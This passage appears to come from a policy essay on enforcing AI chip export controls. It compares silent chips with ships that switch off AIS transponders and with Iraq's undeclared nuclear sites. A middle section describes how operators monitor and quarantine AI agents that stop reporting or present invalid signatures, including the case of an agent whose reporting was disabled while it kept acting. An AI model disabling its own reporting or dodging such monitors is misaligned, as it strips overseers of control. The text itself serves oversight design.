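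People who track ships have a similar problem. Most large ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A crew may switch it off or falsify the ship's position, but interference with satellite navigation can also make many ships in the same area report wrong positions at once. *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the data company Kpler agreed in October 2026 to use Airbus's satellite images to help distinguish tampering by crews from interference.

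For chips, the independent evidence could come from the site's internet provider, which would know whether the cable was broken. The monitoring service should treat the outage as one alarm and require every chip to respond within a day of the connection's return. In this example, 1,940 chips would respond, and the service could identify the 60 that were missing. It shouldn't close the alarm before this check, because a smuggler could cut the connection deliberately and remove chips while the outage looked like an accident. If the site stayed offline for more than a few days, inspectors would have to check the chips in person.

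### Responding to a silent chip

The response to an alarm should start with easy steps that don't involve accusing anyone. The deadlines below are suggestions, apart from the one for returns, which comes from Avellar and Grunewald.

1. Repeat the query. For 24 hours, several landmark servers try the chip again over different routes. Software can do all of this, and in the first example it would clear 39 of the 49 honest silences.
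2. Ask for an explanation. The owner has two working days to say what happened and provide evidence that someone else can confirm, such as the manufacturer's record of a warranty return.
3. Request a return or a video check. If the explanation is missing or doubtful, BIS or an auditor chooses some of the silent chips and asks the owner to ship them within 24 to 48 hours. Where removing a GPU would stop a whole server, the auditor can first ask to see it on live video, though this is weaker evidence.
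4. Visit. If the owner misses the deadline or a chip shows signs of tampering, inspectors go to the site. They should check some of the chips that answer as well as those that don't.

A GPU that has failed completely can't sign a nonce, so a signature check can't distinguish it from a good dummy. The manufacturer would have to examine it. The registry should then mark the chip as retired so that it doesn't cause an alarm every day.

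The second and third steps warn the owner, which is the main drawback of this order. A smuggler could use those days to stage a warehouse or borrow chips from another site. Inspectors should therefore skip to an unannounced visit if a chip responds from the wrong place, if the owner has already given a false explanation, or if many chips from one site fail to respond while the rest of the site is online. The 60 missing chips at each site would meet the last condition. At the earlier estimate of $20,000 a visit, inspecting all five sites would cost $100,000, while the 300 missing chips are worth about $11 million at $37,500 each.

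A visit can confirm a violation but can't punish it. Avellar and Grunewald stress that officials still have to investigate and take enforcement action.

### Responding to a suspect agent

An agent can make thousands of tool calls in the time its operator takes to read an email alert, so software has to respond first. The response also depends on who detects the problem. The operator's monitor detects when an agent stops reporting, but an invalid signature shows up at a website whose owner may know nothing about the operator.

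| Step | The agent goes silent | The agent's signature is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Check again | The status server probes the agent once. | The site fetches the key directory again and asks for a new signature that includes a nonce. |
| Limit the damage | The operator's software gives the agent no new work and stops renewing its credentials. | The site treats the request as unsigned and holds any payment. |
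| Compare records | The operator asks whether the model vendor or other services still see activity. | The site asks the provider whether its agent sent the request, using contact details from the provider's own website. |
| Isolate | The operator quarantines the agent and revokes its access if it is still acting. | The site blocks the sender, and the provider replaces the key if it finds signs of theft. |
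| Investigate | The operator checks half-finished tasks before restarting the agent. | If the sender did harm, the victim can ask model vendors to search for text that it read. |

The Agent Status Protocol includes the single probe as an option. In Gosmar and colleagues' design, the server sends a request to a web address that the agent supplied when it registered. If the agent answers, the fault is probably in its reporting. If it doesn't, it has probably crashed or lost its connection. The probe doesn't clear the alarm, and it works only for agents that accept incoming connections.

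An agent that stops reporting but keeps making model calls is more worrying than one that stops both, because someone may have disabled its reporting. In doubtful cases like this, the protocol lets a guardrail mark the agent "under review". A separate coordinator then compares the alert with other evidence before it quarantines the agent, restricts its permissions or clears it. Gosmar and colleagues also suggest restricting agents when the guardrail that monitors them stops reporting.

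Outages can share a cause here too. If hundreds of agents go silent together, the most likely cause is the network or the status server, and quarantining them all could turn a monitoring fault into a shutdown. The operator should check the monitor first, while still using short-lived credentials for the agents that can do the most damage.

An invalid signature is poor evidence against the agent it names. The signature may have expired, a clock may be wrong, or a server along the way may have altered the request. Anyone can also attach a made-up signature and another company's address to a request. If providers automatically suspended agents reported for invalid signatures, an attacker could shut down a rival's agent by sending a few bad requests in its name.

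### Undeclared buildings in Iraq

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), inspectors visited declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Those facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site.

The rest of the site contained part of a secret nuclear programme, and other parts were elsewhere. Iraq's declaration in April 1991, after the Gulf War, still left out uranium enrichment plants and the weapons facilities at Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa, according to an IAEA text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors could have counted everything on their list correctly and still missed all of this.

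The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors access to more places and information. The IAEA later argued that it could have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings if it had had this authority in 1991. PNNL, a US national laboratory, published a recollection of the inspections that draws a similar lesson about looking for undeclared material at declared locations.

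The combined scheme for chips would fail in the same way if inspectors looked only at registered chips in the halls on the owner's map. Inspectors need the right to enter the whole site, and they should compare its electricity use with its inventory. With cooling and the rest of the servers, 2,000 GPUs might draw about 3 megawatts, so if the site drew 6, inspectors would have reason to look for another hall. Scher and Thiergart add interviews and whistleblower programmes, which they think are likely to work for many kinds of claim.

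In one respect, chips are easier to track than uranium, which Iraq could produce in secret. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a registry can begin at the factory, and registered chips moved to a secret data centre would be missing from where they should be. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to searching for hidden data centres. The advantage doesn't extend to chips sold before the registry began, chips from manufacturers outside it or chips resold without a record. To reduce unrecorded resales, CNAS suggests that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner.

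### Ships that don't report

AIS was designed to prevent collisions, but governments and researchers also use it to monitor fishing and trade. Satellite images can show how many ships it misses.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions. It found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity did not appear in public tracking. These figures don't show how many crews switched their transponders off, because some vessels don't have to carry one and many of the missing transport ships were in parts of Asia where satellites receive the signals poorly.

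The gap persists in newer data. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (2025) found that 67% of the fishing vessels detected in coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024 were untracked, and 80% in areas with the strictest category of protection. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* adds that untracked vessels were present in the protected waters of EU countries, even though AIS reporting is mandatory there.

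Deliberately switching off AIS accounts for much less. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, looked for this among fishing vessels that did use AIS. They counted only signal gaps that lasted at least 12 hours, happened more than 50 nautical miles from shore and began where reception was good, to filter out innocent ones. In a test on labelled cases, 86% of the gaps their method flagged were deliberate. They found 55,368 suspected cases between 2017 and 2019, which hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity.

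Some of these crews had lawful reasons, such as hiding from pirates or keeping a good fishing ground secret, but others did not. The *Oyang 77* switched off its transponder nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and charged it with illegal fishing there. Repeated shutoffs near a boundary were a good reason to investigate, though a single one would have meant little.

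Without such filters, most silence can be innocent. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) found that gaps in tracking hid 6–19% of fishing activity in that region. Deliberate switch-offs accounted for only 11–16% of the hidden activity, and technical problems such as poor satellite coverage accounted for the rest. If silent chips followed the same pattern, more than four in five would be innocent, compared with one in seven in the example with 300 diverted chips. Data centres have better connections than fishing boats, but the difference is large enough that BIS should measure the rate of innocent silence before it penalises anyone for silence.

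The combined scheme handles this problem better than AIS does, as long as it includes nearly every chip and investigators account for every chip that stays silent. Exempting older GPUs or offline clusters would recreate the largest gap in ship tracking. Silent chips are also harder to investigate than silent ships in one respect, because a satellite can photograph a ship without its owner's permission but can't see whether a GPU is inside a server. Investigators therefore need to be able to enter the building.
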